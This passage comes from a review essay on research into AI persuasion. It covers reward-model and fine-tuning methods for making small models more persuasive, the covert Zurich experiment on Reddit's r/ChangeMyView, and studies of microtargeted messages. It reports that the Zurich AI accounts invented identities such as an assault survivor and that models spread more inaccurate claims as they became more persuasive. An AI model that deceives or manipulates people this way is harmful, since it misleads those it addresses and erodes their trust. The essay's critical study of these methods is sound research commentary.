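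An open-weight reward model would remove the dependence on OpenAI. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since 2024, and one might now predict people's reactions as well as the fine-tuned GPT-4o did. The British experiments did not test whether an open-weight model could do this, or how small it could be.

The training data would be harder to replace. At nine minutes each, 56,283 conversations take about 8,400 hours. At an assumed rate of £9 an hour, paying participants for that time would cost about £76,000, excluding the questionnaires, recruitment fees and computing. A political party or a government could afford that, but few individuals could. The team has published its code and summary data but has kept the conversations private to protect the participants. Fewer conversations might be enough, but the researchers did not test this by training reward models on smaller samples.

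The small Llama also started from a low level of persuasiveness. Its plain version used the researchers' own conversation training, which was less thorough than what commercial developers do. The first experiment tested both kinds of training on one model, Alibaba's Qwen1.5 with 72 billion weights. The researchers' version had an effect of 6.3 points and Alibaba's chat version 8.7. The 2.4-point difference is equal to most of the gain that the reward model gave the small Llama. Someone who downloaded Meta's finished chat version might therefore start with a more persuasive model and gain less from the reward model.

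The small Llama had caught up with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was already several months old and far from the most persuasive model in the study. In the same experiment, the newer GPT-4.5 had an effect of 11.4 points, about 2.5 more than the small Llama with its reward model. In the third experiment, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o reached 11.8 points without a reward model and 12.7 with one.

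The researchers regard the reward model's gain as a lower bound. The software picked a persuasion strategy at random before each conversation, so the reward model could only choose among drafts that followed that strategy. It might have done better if it could have chosen the strategy too. Reinforcement learning could go further by training Llama itself on the reward model's scores. If that worked, the finished model could run on a laptop without GPT-4o. The researchers did not try this, and a model trained that way could also learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, as happened in Zhu and colleagues' personalisation experiments.

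The experiments therefore support only the narrower claim that an organisation with a large set of recorded conversations and access to a capable model to do the scoring can make a small model much more persuasive.

### Adding personal information

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether their models were more persuasive when given more information about the participant. In the first experiment, the prompt for half the participants included their initial rating of the position and their written reasons for it. In the later experiments, the researchers also included personal information in about half of the fine-tuning examples and half of the reward model's examples. This information covered nine further details, including age, gender, education, party, trust in AI and how important the participant considered the issue. The software randomly selected the conversations in which the model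 received the participant's own information.

Personal information made the models 0.43 points more persuasive on average (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). This was an improvement of about 5% over the average effect of 8.5 points without personal information. The table shows some of the separate results.

| Models and training | Gain from personal information | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
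| Open-weight models, prompt only, first experiment | +0.06 | −0.54 to 0.66 |
| GPT-4o, prompt only, first experiment | +0.62 | 0.23 to 1.01 |
| Llama with supervised fine-tuning | +0.02 | −0.81 to 0.85 |
| Llama with the reward model | +0.89 | 0.02 to 1.77 |
| Llama with both | +0.94 | 0.06 to 1.81 |
| Developers' models with the reward model, third experiment | +0.35 | −0.32 to 1.01 |

No estimate exceeded 1 point, although some confidence intervals extend well beyond that. The versions of Llama with the reward model had the largest estimates, but these are too uncertain to show that training on personal data works better than putting it in a prompt. With supervised fine-tuning alone, personal data appeared to make no difference.

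The researchers interpret the small gain as evidence that people mostly respond to the same arguments in similar ways. If an argument that persuades a young Labour voter also persuades an older Conservative, knowing which of them is reading adds little. This fits the results well, but there is another possible explanation. Every participant told the chatbot what they thought during the conversation, so even a model without a profile could answer that person's particular objections. The experiment therefore measures only what a profile adds to an already responsive conversation, not the total effect of adapting to the listener. A profile might matter more for a message that allows no reply, which other researchers have tested with mixed results.

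The profile was also limited to survey answers. An assistant that has stored years of someone's messages would have far more information about that person, but these experiments can't show how much more persuasive that would make it.

### More claims, less accuracy

The choice of persuasion strategy mattered more than personal information. The most effective prompt was an instruction to focus on facts and evidence, especially ones the participant was unlikely to know. It had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the bare instruction to persuade. Prompts based on well-known psychological techniques did worse than the bare instruction. Deep canvassing, which involves first drawing out and acknowledging the other person's views, reduced the effect by 1.5 points, and appeals to the participant's moral values reduced it by 0.8.

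To find out whether facts explained these differences, the researchers had GPT-4o extract every checkable claim from the conversations, 466,769 in all. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Two professional fact-checkers also rated a sample of 198 messages. Their average scores correlated with the model's at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy.

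Prompts that produced more claims were generally more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasiveness between all the versions tested. The researchers conclude that current models persuade largely by supplying a lot of information. However, the eight prompts also differed in tone and structure, which may explain part of the difference in persuasiveness.

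The number of claims also explains little of the reward model's effect on Llama. Selection added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.3 points each would account for about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point gain. The rest may have come from more relevant claims or better answers to participants' objections.

The information was mostly accurate, with 81% of claims scoring above 50. But several of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

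| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the reward model to Llama | +2.32 | −2.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning of Llama | +0.26 | +4.9 |
| March 2025 GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.5 |

Under the prompt that emphasised facts, 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. This difference may also help explain why supervised fine-tuning seemed to improve Llama's accuracy, because models trained this way did not receive that prompt, while some of the comparison models did.

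The reward model's training took no account of accuracy, so some loss of accuracy is unsurprising, but this doesn't show that false claims made the model more persuasive. The researchers tested that possibility by telling the large Llama to use made-up information. Its persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower than with the ordinary facts prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. But the test was weak, because the instruction reduced the share of accurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In a broader analysis that controlled for the total number of claims, the researchers also found no sign that inaccurate claims made the models more persuasive. Inaccuracy therefore looks more like a side effect of producing many claims quickly than the source of the models' influence.

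Finally, the researchers estimated what someone could achieve by combining the most effective model, prompt and training. They used a statistical model to predict how persuasive each conversation would be, then calculated the actual effect of the 500 with the highest predictions. The average effect was 15.9 points, and 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed with the position. These conversations contained 22.5 claims on average. The fact-checking model rated 30% of them inaccurate, or about seven per conversation, compared with about one in a typical conversation. Many participants were probably partly misled, even when the model had no instruction to deceive them.

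The participants in these experiments were all paid to take a survey. Adjusting for the age, sex and education of the UK population hardly changed the results. But the researchers acknowledge that in daily life people may not choose to spend nine minutes discussing politics with a chatbot, and a campaign would have to find a way to get them to.

### Toulouse: supervised fine-tuning that did help

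A smaller French study, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), reached almost the opposite conclusion about training methods. It also used an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, but its participants read texts instead of having a conversation. The 835 participants, all in the United States, each read ten short texts on subjects such as statehood for Washington, DC, and the future of the penny, and rated their agreement with a statement before and after each text. Every text took account of the reader's age, education, politics and personal values, except the neutral texts for the control group.

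The first trained model had learned from conspiracy websites. The next had additional supervised fine-tuning on persuasive arguments that Anthropic collected in 2024. The last had both kinds of training, followed by a form of preference optimisation. For this, the researchers paired arguments for the same claim when one had moved its reader clearly further than the other.

| Source of the text | Average change in agreement, on the study's own scale |
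|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Llama trained on conspiracy websites | 0.103 |
| The same, with supervised fine-tuning on persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| The same, with preference optimisation as well | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Supervised fine-tuning increased the change by 0.30 standard deviations, which is unlikely to be due to chance. This means a random reader of the fine-tuned model's texts showed a larger change than a random reader of the conspiracy-trained model's texts about 58% of the time. Preference optimisation added only 0.03 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

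The French results probably differ from the British ones because the models started with different training. The French team's comparison model had been trained to reproduce web pages, so training on arguments may have taught it how to argue for a position. The British researchers' plain Llama had been trained on ordinary conversations, and its prompts told it to persuade and often explained how, so it had less to learn from examples. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) supports this explanation indirectly. It found that supervised fine-tuning on harmless persuasive text made a 7-billion-weight model attempt persuasion more often without being told to. The study counted attempts and did not measure whether they changed anyone's mind, but a model that rarely tries to persuade can improve by trying more often.

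The training data and the tasks also differed. The French team trained and tested its model on written arguments, so the model could reuse what it had learned fairly directly. The British experiments used conversations, in which the best reply depends on what the other person just said, and a reply that worked on one participant may be useless with the next. The British training examples were also noisy because they included many people whose opinions would have shifted anyway.

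The two teams' results on learning from preferences conflict less than they seem to, because their methods differed. In Toulouse, preference optimisation changed Llama's weights using the same collection of arguments as the supervised fine-tuning, so it may have added little. The British reward model was trained on tens of thousands of conversations, was a much more capable model, and could choose a better reply about seven times per participant. Its success doesn't mean that preference optimisation should have worked in Toulouse.

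The French study was also too small to rule out a useful benefit. With about 175 people in each group, the true effect of preference optimisation could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.18 to +0.24 standard deviations. Dalmiere and colleagues point out that the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the methods are equally good. Readers can't directly compare their d = 0.30 with the British results, which are in points, because each French score averages ten issues, which removes much of the random variation and makes d larger.

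The French study is weak evidence that a fine-tuned small model is generally more persuasive than a large commercial one. Its GPT-4 texts, written with a persuasive prompt and the reader's personal details, worked no better than neutral ones, whereas in the British experiments a 200-word message from GPT-4o without any persuasion training moved readers by 6 points. GPT-4 may have written balanced texts that moved readers in both directions, so that the effects cancelled out in the average. The study is better evidence that supervised fine-tuning can improve a small model that starts out as a poor persuader.

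### Practising on simulated listeners

Reinforcement learning against simulated listeners would avoid the cost of recruiting people. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), three small open-weight models played a game against listeners that changed their beliefs according to mathematical rules. Two numbers determined how much weight a listener gave to new evidence and to its earlier beliefs. When the listeners in training varied widely, the models learned strategies that worked on almost all types of listener. All three then outperformed GPT-5-mini, a more capable general model, at the same game.

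In a more realistic conversation, a listener might change their mind after seven replies, and a single reward at the end wouldn't show which reply made the difference. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, address this by using another language model as the listener. After every turn, their software reads three measures of the listener's state of mind from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, so the persuader can receive a reward for each reply.

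Simulated listeners would let many more people afford to train a persuasive model, but only if the skill transfers to human beings. A model trained to win a game against a formula may learn only how to exploit that formula. A language model playing a voter may change its answers in response to arguments that real voters would ignore. The British researchers avoided this problem by training on real people's changes of opinion, which made their data expensive to collect.

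## A model fine-tuned on one forum's winning arguments: the Zurich experiment on Reddit

The British researchers paid tens of thousands of people to find out which conversations changed their minds. Members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, record similar information for free. A member posts an opinion and invites others to argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's view, even partly, the poster awards its writer a "delta". The forum's archive is therefore ready-made training data for a model meant to persuade its members.

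Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich tested such a model on the forum without telling its members. The researchers, who have remained anonymous, summarised the experiment in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* They compared a model adapted to the group with messages tailored to individual readers, using the same forum and the same measure.

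### How the accounts wrote their comments

For each new post, Claude 3.5 Sonnet first checked whether a model could answer it without knowing about anything after 2023. The software then randomly assigned the post to one of three conditions, balancing topics and reading difficulty between them:

- **Generic:** the models saw only the post's title and text.
- **Personalised:** the models also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
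- **Community aligned:** a copy of GPT-4o wrote the replies after fine-tuning on earlier comments that had earned deltas, so that it would follow the forum's style and unwritten rules.

In every condition, the software produced 16 candidate replies, and an AI judge chose one in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content, and one of the team's accounts posted it after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes.

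In a knockout tournament among 16 drafts, the best draft must win four matches in a row. If the judge has a 60% chance of picking it in each match, that draft wins the tournament only 13% of the time, compared with 6% for a draft picked at random. The researchers did not report how often the judge's preferences matched those of the forum's posters.

### The results

The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but more than half of these later disappeared from the forum. That left 478 to analyse.

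| Source of the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval | Percentile among regular users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% | 99th | 98th |
| Generic | 17% | 12% to 23% | 98th | 96th |
| Community aligned | 9% | 5% to 14% | 88th | 75th |
| Human members | 3% | 2% to 3% | – | – |

The percentiles compare each condition with individual members. Regular users had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment, and experts had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year.

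If the 478 posts were split equally among the three conditions, each had about 159. With samples that small, the true difference between the personalised and generic conditions could plausibly be from 7 points in favour of the generic replies to 10 points in favour of the personalised ones. The fine-tuned model did 8 points worse than the generic condition. That difference is probably real, but its confidence interval runs from about half a point to 15 points.

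### Why the fine-tuned model may have done worse

The experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning made GPT-4o less persuasive, because no condition used only the original GPT-4o to write the replies. In the other two conditions, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 all supplied drafts. If Claude was the most persuasive of the three, the generic condition could have beaten GPT-4o whether or not GPT-4o was fine-tuned. Three models also probably produce more varied drafts than one, which gives a judge more to choose from.

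The judge may also have been less useful for the fine-tuned model, because an AI judge that scores polished prose higher might pick the wrong draft from a set written in the casual style of forum members. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) examines how AI and human judgments of what persuades can differ. A model that predicts the forum's own approval, like those Goyal and colleagues trained on Reddit votes, might have ranked the drafts better.

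Fine-tuning may nevertheless have done some harm. Some winning comments probably succeeded by luck, as did some of the British training conversations. Supervised fine-tuning on those conversations barely improved persuasion. A model trained on winning comments also learns to reproduce any weak reasoning and evidence in them.

Training GPT-4o to imitate members could also have reduced the advantage a general model has in supplying facts. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label the tactics in 1,532 of the accounts' comments, which the forum's moderators had released with Reddit's permission. About 75% of the comments cited outside sources such as laws or research, whereas earlier studies had found that most human counter-arguments on the forum made no claim to authority. If outside evidence helped to persuade posters, a model trained to write like members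 would have lost part of that benefit. Nobody can check this from the released comments, because they aren't labelled by experimental condition.

A fairer test would have used GPT-4o to write all the drafts, both with and without fine-tuning. Still, the fine-tuned model earned deltas at about three times the average human rate. Training on a forum's winning arguments can therefore produce a persuasive model, although in this case a general model without that training may have done better.

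### What a delta measures

The experiment's only measure of success is whether the original poster awards a delta. *Change My View?* (2026), a study of the forum's older discussions, treats the delta as an idiosyncratic signal that almost certainly misses smaller changes of opinion.

A delta can also overstate how much a poster's view changed. In an example from the Zurich abstract, the poster who wanted higher pay for some teachers awarded a delta and thanked the commenter for pointing out factors the poster had ignored, but may still have favoured higher pay. Ratings like those in the British experiments would have shown how far the poster moved and whether the change lasted. The posters had also asked for counter-arguments, so an 18% success rate is weak evidence of how often the model would persuade people who had not.

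The experiment also mixed persuasion with deception. According to Jaidka and Ahmed, 43% of the comments claimed a personal identity, and 65% appealed to first-hand experience, which a language model doesn't have. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* describes one account that posed as a male survivor of sexual assault and another that claimed to have been a surrogate mother while arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy. Any effect of these false claims was manipulation, and its size is unknown because the experiment had no condition that prohibited them.

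### The human baseline and the missing posts

The human rate of 3% covers only direct replies to a post, since the forum's rules require these to challenge the poster's view. The researchers counted a human reply as successful if the poster awarded a delta anywhere in the discussion below it. This can overstate the human rate, because someone else's later comment may have earned the delta.

In other respects the comparison favoured the AI accounts. Many people quickly write a sentence or two, while the AI comments had a median length of 226 words and each was chosen over 15 alternatives. The AI comments were also posted early, though the researchers report that the results held after accounting for timing. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), which uses another set of discussions from the forum, gives a typical success rate of 10%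 to 15%. Against that baseline, the generic and personalised replies would have had only a modest lead and the fine-tuned model none. The claim that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people therefore depends heavily on which human comments it is compared with.

The percentiles are more informative because they exclude occasional commenters. Later research makes the general finding more credible. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers and world championship debaters, among others, in nearly 19,000 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts had chosen their issues and prepared in advance. After coaching, the experts could match an AI system only when the researchers restricted it to human speed and message length.

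The missing posts may also have biased the results. They disappeared after the accounts had commented, so the comments may have influenced which posts survived. For example, a poster irritated by a reply might have deleted the discussion, which would have removed a failure from the data. If none of the missing posts would have produced a delta, the success rates would fall to about 8% for the personalised and generic conditions and 4% for the fine-tuned model. All three would still exceed the 3% baseline, but by much less.

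The Decoder reports larger totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a success rate of just under 8%. The 478 analysed posts produced about 70 deltas, a rate of about 15%. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the larger totals may include follow-up comments and discussions that later disappeared, but the gap shows how much the result depends on which comments are counted.

### The case for secrecy and the objections to it

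The researchers argued that earlier experiments on AI persuasion were too artificial. Participants were often paid and knew someone was observing them, which may have changed how they responded. On r/ChangeMyView, people were already asking strangers to challenge their opinions. The researchers told the moderators in a message that the study would have been impossible if users had known a comment came from AI. They admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments and apologised, but thought the importance of the subject justified breaking it.

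The moderators objected that nobody had agreed to take part. They told the forum about the experiment on 26 April 2025, more than a month after the researchers had first contacted them. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the moderators said they were happy to help researchers who asked beforehand, and that they had already taken part in other studies. They also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on members. That method avoids deceiving anyone, but it can't show whether the person who wrote a post would have changed their mind. This gave the researchers a scientific reason to want a live test, but it did not entitle them to bypass the moderators.

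The profiling of posters caused further anger. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the prompt the team used to guess their characteristics. In it, the team falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent and that there was no need to worry about ethics or privacy. The moderators also complained that the team had moved to personalised arguments without a new ethics review.

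The researchers replied that they had checked every comment and that "none of the comments advocate for harmful positions", as quoted in the AI Incident Database. Yet The Decoder reports that one account argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed. Either the check missed that comment or the researchers defined harm too narrowly to include it.

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, set out the usual conditions for research without prior consent. The risk must be no greater than in daily life, there must be no other way to answer the question, and the knowledge must be worth the intrusion. Researchers must also inform participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission, as a researcher needs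 a school's permission to run a study there. She thought posing as a trauma therapist probably made the study more than low-risk, but acknowledged that a committee might not have foreseen it.

The experiment may have harmed more than the people who received the comments. Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. The researchers concluded that members had difficulty recognising AI, because none had raised concerns that the researchers' accounts were using it. But a Reddit spokesperson said in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* that the company had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure. Members' failure to notice the accounts is therefore poor evidence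 that a covert campaign would escape a platform's detection.

### The university's response and the unpublished study

The extended abstract states that the University of Zurich's ethics committee approved the study. According to the university, however, the committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not legally binding, and the researchers did not follow it.

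The university had issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, but in its first reply to the moderators it defended the value of the research, described the risks as minimal, and said that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands.

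The researchers then decided not to publish the full study. They issued a second, fuller apology and permanently stopped using the data. Other scientists therefore have only the abstract, the preregistration and the released comments. They can't check the missing posts or compare the conditions themselves. The university promised stricter reviews and said its committee would consult online communities before future experiments.

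In Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university also says that the lead researcher left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that the researchers are responsible for the project. When the article was published, Zurich's data protection commissioner was still considering whom to investigate, if anyone. Neither the commissioner nor Reddit appears to have announced an outcome since.

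A field experiment from November 2026 partly supports the researchers' complaint about artificial studies. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that covertly argued against participants' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, the chatbot had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. Survey experiments may be a poor guide to everyday influence, as the Zurich team argued, but Kalla's results suggest that such experiments overstate the danger.

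## Whether tailoring a message to its reader makes it more persuasive

In the Zurich experiment, replies personalised to the poster did barely better than generic ones, earning a delta 18% of the time compared with 17%. Many people who warn about AI persuasion assume a much larger difference. They describe a model that uses each voter's profile to find the argument that will persuade that voter, a practice known in politics as microtargeting. Researchers have tested this since at least 2023, with conflicting results.

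Tailoring can only help if people respond differently to the same arguments. Suppose an argument about jobs moves half an audience by 8 points and the other half by 6, while an argument about prices moves the first half by 6 and the second by 8. Sending everyone the same argument moves opinion by 7 points on average, compared with 8 if each half gets its better argument and 6 if each gets its worse one. Tailoring gains 1 point over a generic message, but an experiment that compares matched messages with mismatched ones would measure a gain of 2. If the model picks the wrong argument for a quarter of the readers, the gain over a generic message falls to half a point. If the jobs argument works better on everyone, tailoring adds nothing over sending everyone that argument.

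### Advertisements matched to personality

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known positive results in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*. They ran four studies with 1,788 participants, mostly using versions of ChatGPT to write advertisements and political appeals aimed at people with a particular trait. For example, they requested one iPhone ad for someone extraverted and enthusiastic, and another for someone reserved and quiet. Participants judged the messages and took a personality test.

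The researchers ran 33 tests of whether people responded better to messages that matched their own traits. Twenty gave a statistically significant result in the expected direction, when chance alone would produce one or two. Matching worked most consistently for extraversion and openness to new experiences, and not at all for agreeableness. Telling participants that an AI had written the ads for particular personalities made no detectable difference.

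Most of these tests compared matched messages with mismatched ones. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that the results could therefore reflect the harm of a bad match as well as the benefit of a good one. Only the last study compared tailored ads with generic ones. Its 297 participants, whose personalities the researchers already knew, saw both kinds of ad for a weekend in Rome and for Nike sneakers.

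When the researchers compared responses to only the first ad each person saw, tailoring raised the amount people would pay for the trip by $117, on a scale that went up to $2,000. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly $5 to $228. When they compared each person's answers to both ads, the gain was $58. For the sneakers, the gains in the same two comparisons were $5 and $2, and neither was statistically significant.

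Even the result for Rome may not be entirely due to the match with the reader's personality. In the paper's printed examples, the generic ad has about 70 words and the three tailored ads have 95 to 120. A longer, livelier ad might be more persuasive whatever the reader's personality. Showing some participants an ad written for a different personality would have tested this.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found a similar benefit with real political ads from Facebook. People rated an ad as more persuasive when its appeal to openness matched their own level of openness. These ratings are evidence of which ads people find convincing, but they don't show whether anyone changed their mind.

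### GPT-4 against human debaters

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a direct measurement of changes of opinion. The study involved 900 Americans in 600 short online debates on questions like whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. In half the conditions, the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

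An often-quoted figure from this study is that GPT-4 with personal data increased the odds of higher agreement with the opponent by 81.2%, compared with human debaters who had no data. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 30% of the people who debated a human reached a certain level of agreement, the odds would be 0.43. Raising them by 81.2% gives 0.78, which is a chance of 44%. In this example, the 81.2% increase in odds means that 14 more people in every hundred would reach that level.

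The second figure, 64.4%, converts the odds ratio into a probability:

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644

When the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human without it 64.4% of the time. This figure is not the share of participants who changed their minds.

Both figures combine the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 personal data. Other comparisons help separate the two effects.

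| Comparison | Change in the odds of higher agreement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with data, against humans without | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without data, against humans without | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Humans with data, against humans without | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 with data, against GPT-4 without | +48.7% | −2.9% to +127.6% |

The last row shows the effect of tailoring alone. The original paper described this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04), and other researchers cited the study as evidence that personalisation works. In September 2026, an *Author Correction* by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported a calculation error. The correct value is P = 0.07, and they now advise caution in attributing GPT-4's advantage to personalisation.

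The corrected result still suggests a benefit. On the same measure as the 64.4%, GPT-4 was more persuasive with personal data than without it about 60% of the time, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 69%. With 50 debates in each of the 12 conditions, the experiment was too small to distinguish a large benefit from none.

The debate format also makes the result hard to apply elsewhere. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, participants tended to move towards their assigned side, so part of GPT-4's advantage with personal data came from preventing this shift. The researchers also limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. The British experiments suggest that models persuade largely by supplying many facts, so this limit may have made GPT-4 without personal data less persuasive and left more room for personal data to help.

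### Political messages that gained nothing from tailoring

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, used a much larger sample of 8,587 Americans. In July 2023 they had GPT-4 write 200-word arguments on four political issues while participants took the survey. Some participants read a generic argument. Others read one tailored to between one and nine facts about them, from a list of ten that included age, religion, occupation and party. A third group read arguments tailored to incorrect facts about them, and a control group read nothing.

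| Issue | Correctly tailored | Generic | Falsely tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

The figures are persuasive effects in points. On average, generic arguments were slightly more persuasive than correctly tailored ones, although the difference could be due to chance. On China and NATO, they were significantly more persuasive. The reported averages and P value imply that the true overall difference was probably between 3.6 points in favour of generic arguments and 0.9 points in favour of tailored ones. A small benefit from tailoring is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely for these messages.

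More data about the reader did not reliably help either. Each additional fact changed the effect by 0.13 points on average, which was not statistically significant, and no single kind of fact worked better than the others.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three explanations. The best arguments for a policy may appeal to most people. GPT-4's picture of what particular groups believe may have been inaccurate. Or it may have captured a group's most common view but written as if every member held it, which would produce stereotyped messages. If either of the last two explanations is right, better models could tailor messages more effectively.

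The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected in a published letter that GPT-4 had not tailored the messages enough, and that simple demographic facts were a poor substitute for psychological traits. Hackenburg and Margetts, in their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), accepted the first point, since their participants had been only slightly more likely to say that a tailored message would persuade someone like themselves. On the second, they answered that party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns have this information but rarely know a voter's personality. They also denied having concluded that personalisation can't work.

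These results from 2023 and 2024 are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were much weaker than current ones. But later experiments have not found a large benefit from tailoring in politics. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two American studies in which neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the much larger British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues measured a gain of 0.43 points from personal information, which is so small that most earlier studies could have missed it.

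### Donations, advertisements and heartbeats

Newer experiments have looked for effects outside political opinion. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested appeals for cancer charities in two experiments with 658 and 642 Americans. Each participant saw six short social media posts, some written by people and some by GPT-4.5, and could divide a bonus of 10 cents between the charities and themselves. Each post was either generic, tailored to the participant's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, or tailored to someone very different. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post written for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

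In the first experiment, correctly tailored posts raised no more in donations than generic ones, and falsely tailored posts raised less. In the second, correctly tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus, generic posts 11.1% and falsely tailored posts 11.0%. Compared with generic posts, correctly tailored posts therefore raised about a quarter of a cent more each, and false tailoring no longer reduced donations. But in both experiments, participants found the AI's falsely tailored posts less persuasive than its generic ones.

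The AI posts were the same in both experiments, so better AI writing can't explain why tailoring helped only in the second. The human writers changed, from students and researchers in the behavioural sciences writing for every kind of reader to ordinary people writing for readers like themselves. The new writers' posts may have produced much of the 13.7% gain, which combines human and AI posts. However, the effect of tailoring on donations did not differ significantly between human and AI writers, so chance could also explain why the two experiments had different results.

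The posts also competed for the same 10 cents, so a tailored post could take money from another charity without making the participant more generous. The experiments don't show whether tailoring increases total giving.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) is less informative about tailoring, because it compared AI with human writers, not tailored ads with generic ones. In the first study, 400 participants chose between ads that AI and people had written for particular personality traits. They chose the AI ads 51.1% of the time, which is no better than chance. In the second study, the ads used general principles such as appeals to authority or scarcity, and 800 participants chose the AI ads 59.1% of the time. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the second study was newer and also used images, so the difference doesn't establish that AI is better at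 general persuasion than at tailoring.

The largest reported benefit comes from the smallest experiment, *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), in which 24 people wore a virtual reality headset while GPT-4 Turbo argued against opinions they held. In half of the conversations, the software secretly or openly gave the model measurements of the participant's heart rate and pupil size. Secretly giving it the measurements raised participants' ratings of its persuasiveness by 1.42 points on a seven-point scale. Across all the conversations, participants' opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the model's position when it had the measurements (confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). They moved at least one point towards it in 53% of conversations with the measurements and 26% of those without.

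But when the model received the measurements, it was also instructed to infer the participant's state of mind and choose a suitable tone. These instructions may have made it more persuasive whatever the measurements were. In these conversations, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% in the others, so it may have persuaded people by asserting more and asking less. In a preliminary test, judges rarely noticed any adaptation to emotion when the model received only the data or only the instructions, but almost always noticed it when the model received both. This shows that the combination changed the replies, but not that the model inferred anyone's feelings correctly. Giving the model another person's heart rate with the same instructions would show whether the participant's own measurements made it more persuasive.

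In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that AI and people were about equally persuasive. The difference was 0.02 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Only one of the seven studies, by Salvi and colleagues, had tested personalisation, which they call understudied, so the review can't show whether tailoring works. Personalisation was so thinly covered partly because the review included only studies that compared AI with human persuaders. This excluded Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, which had no human writers.

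### Why the experiments disagree

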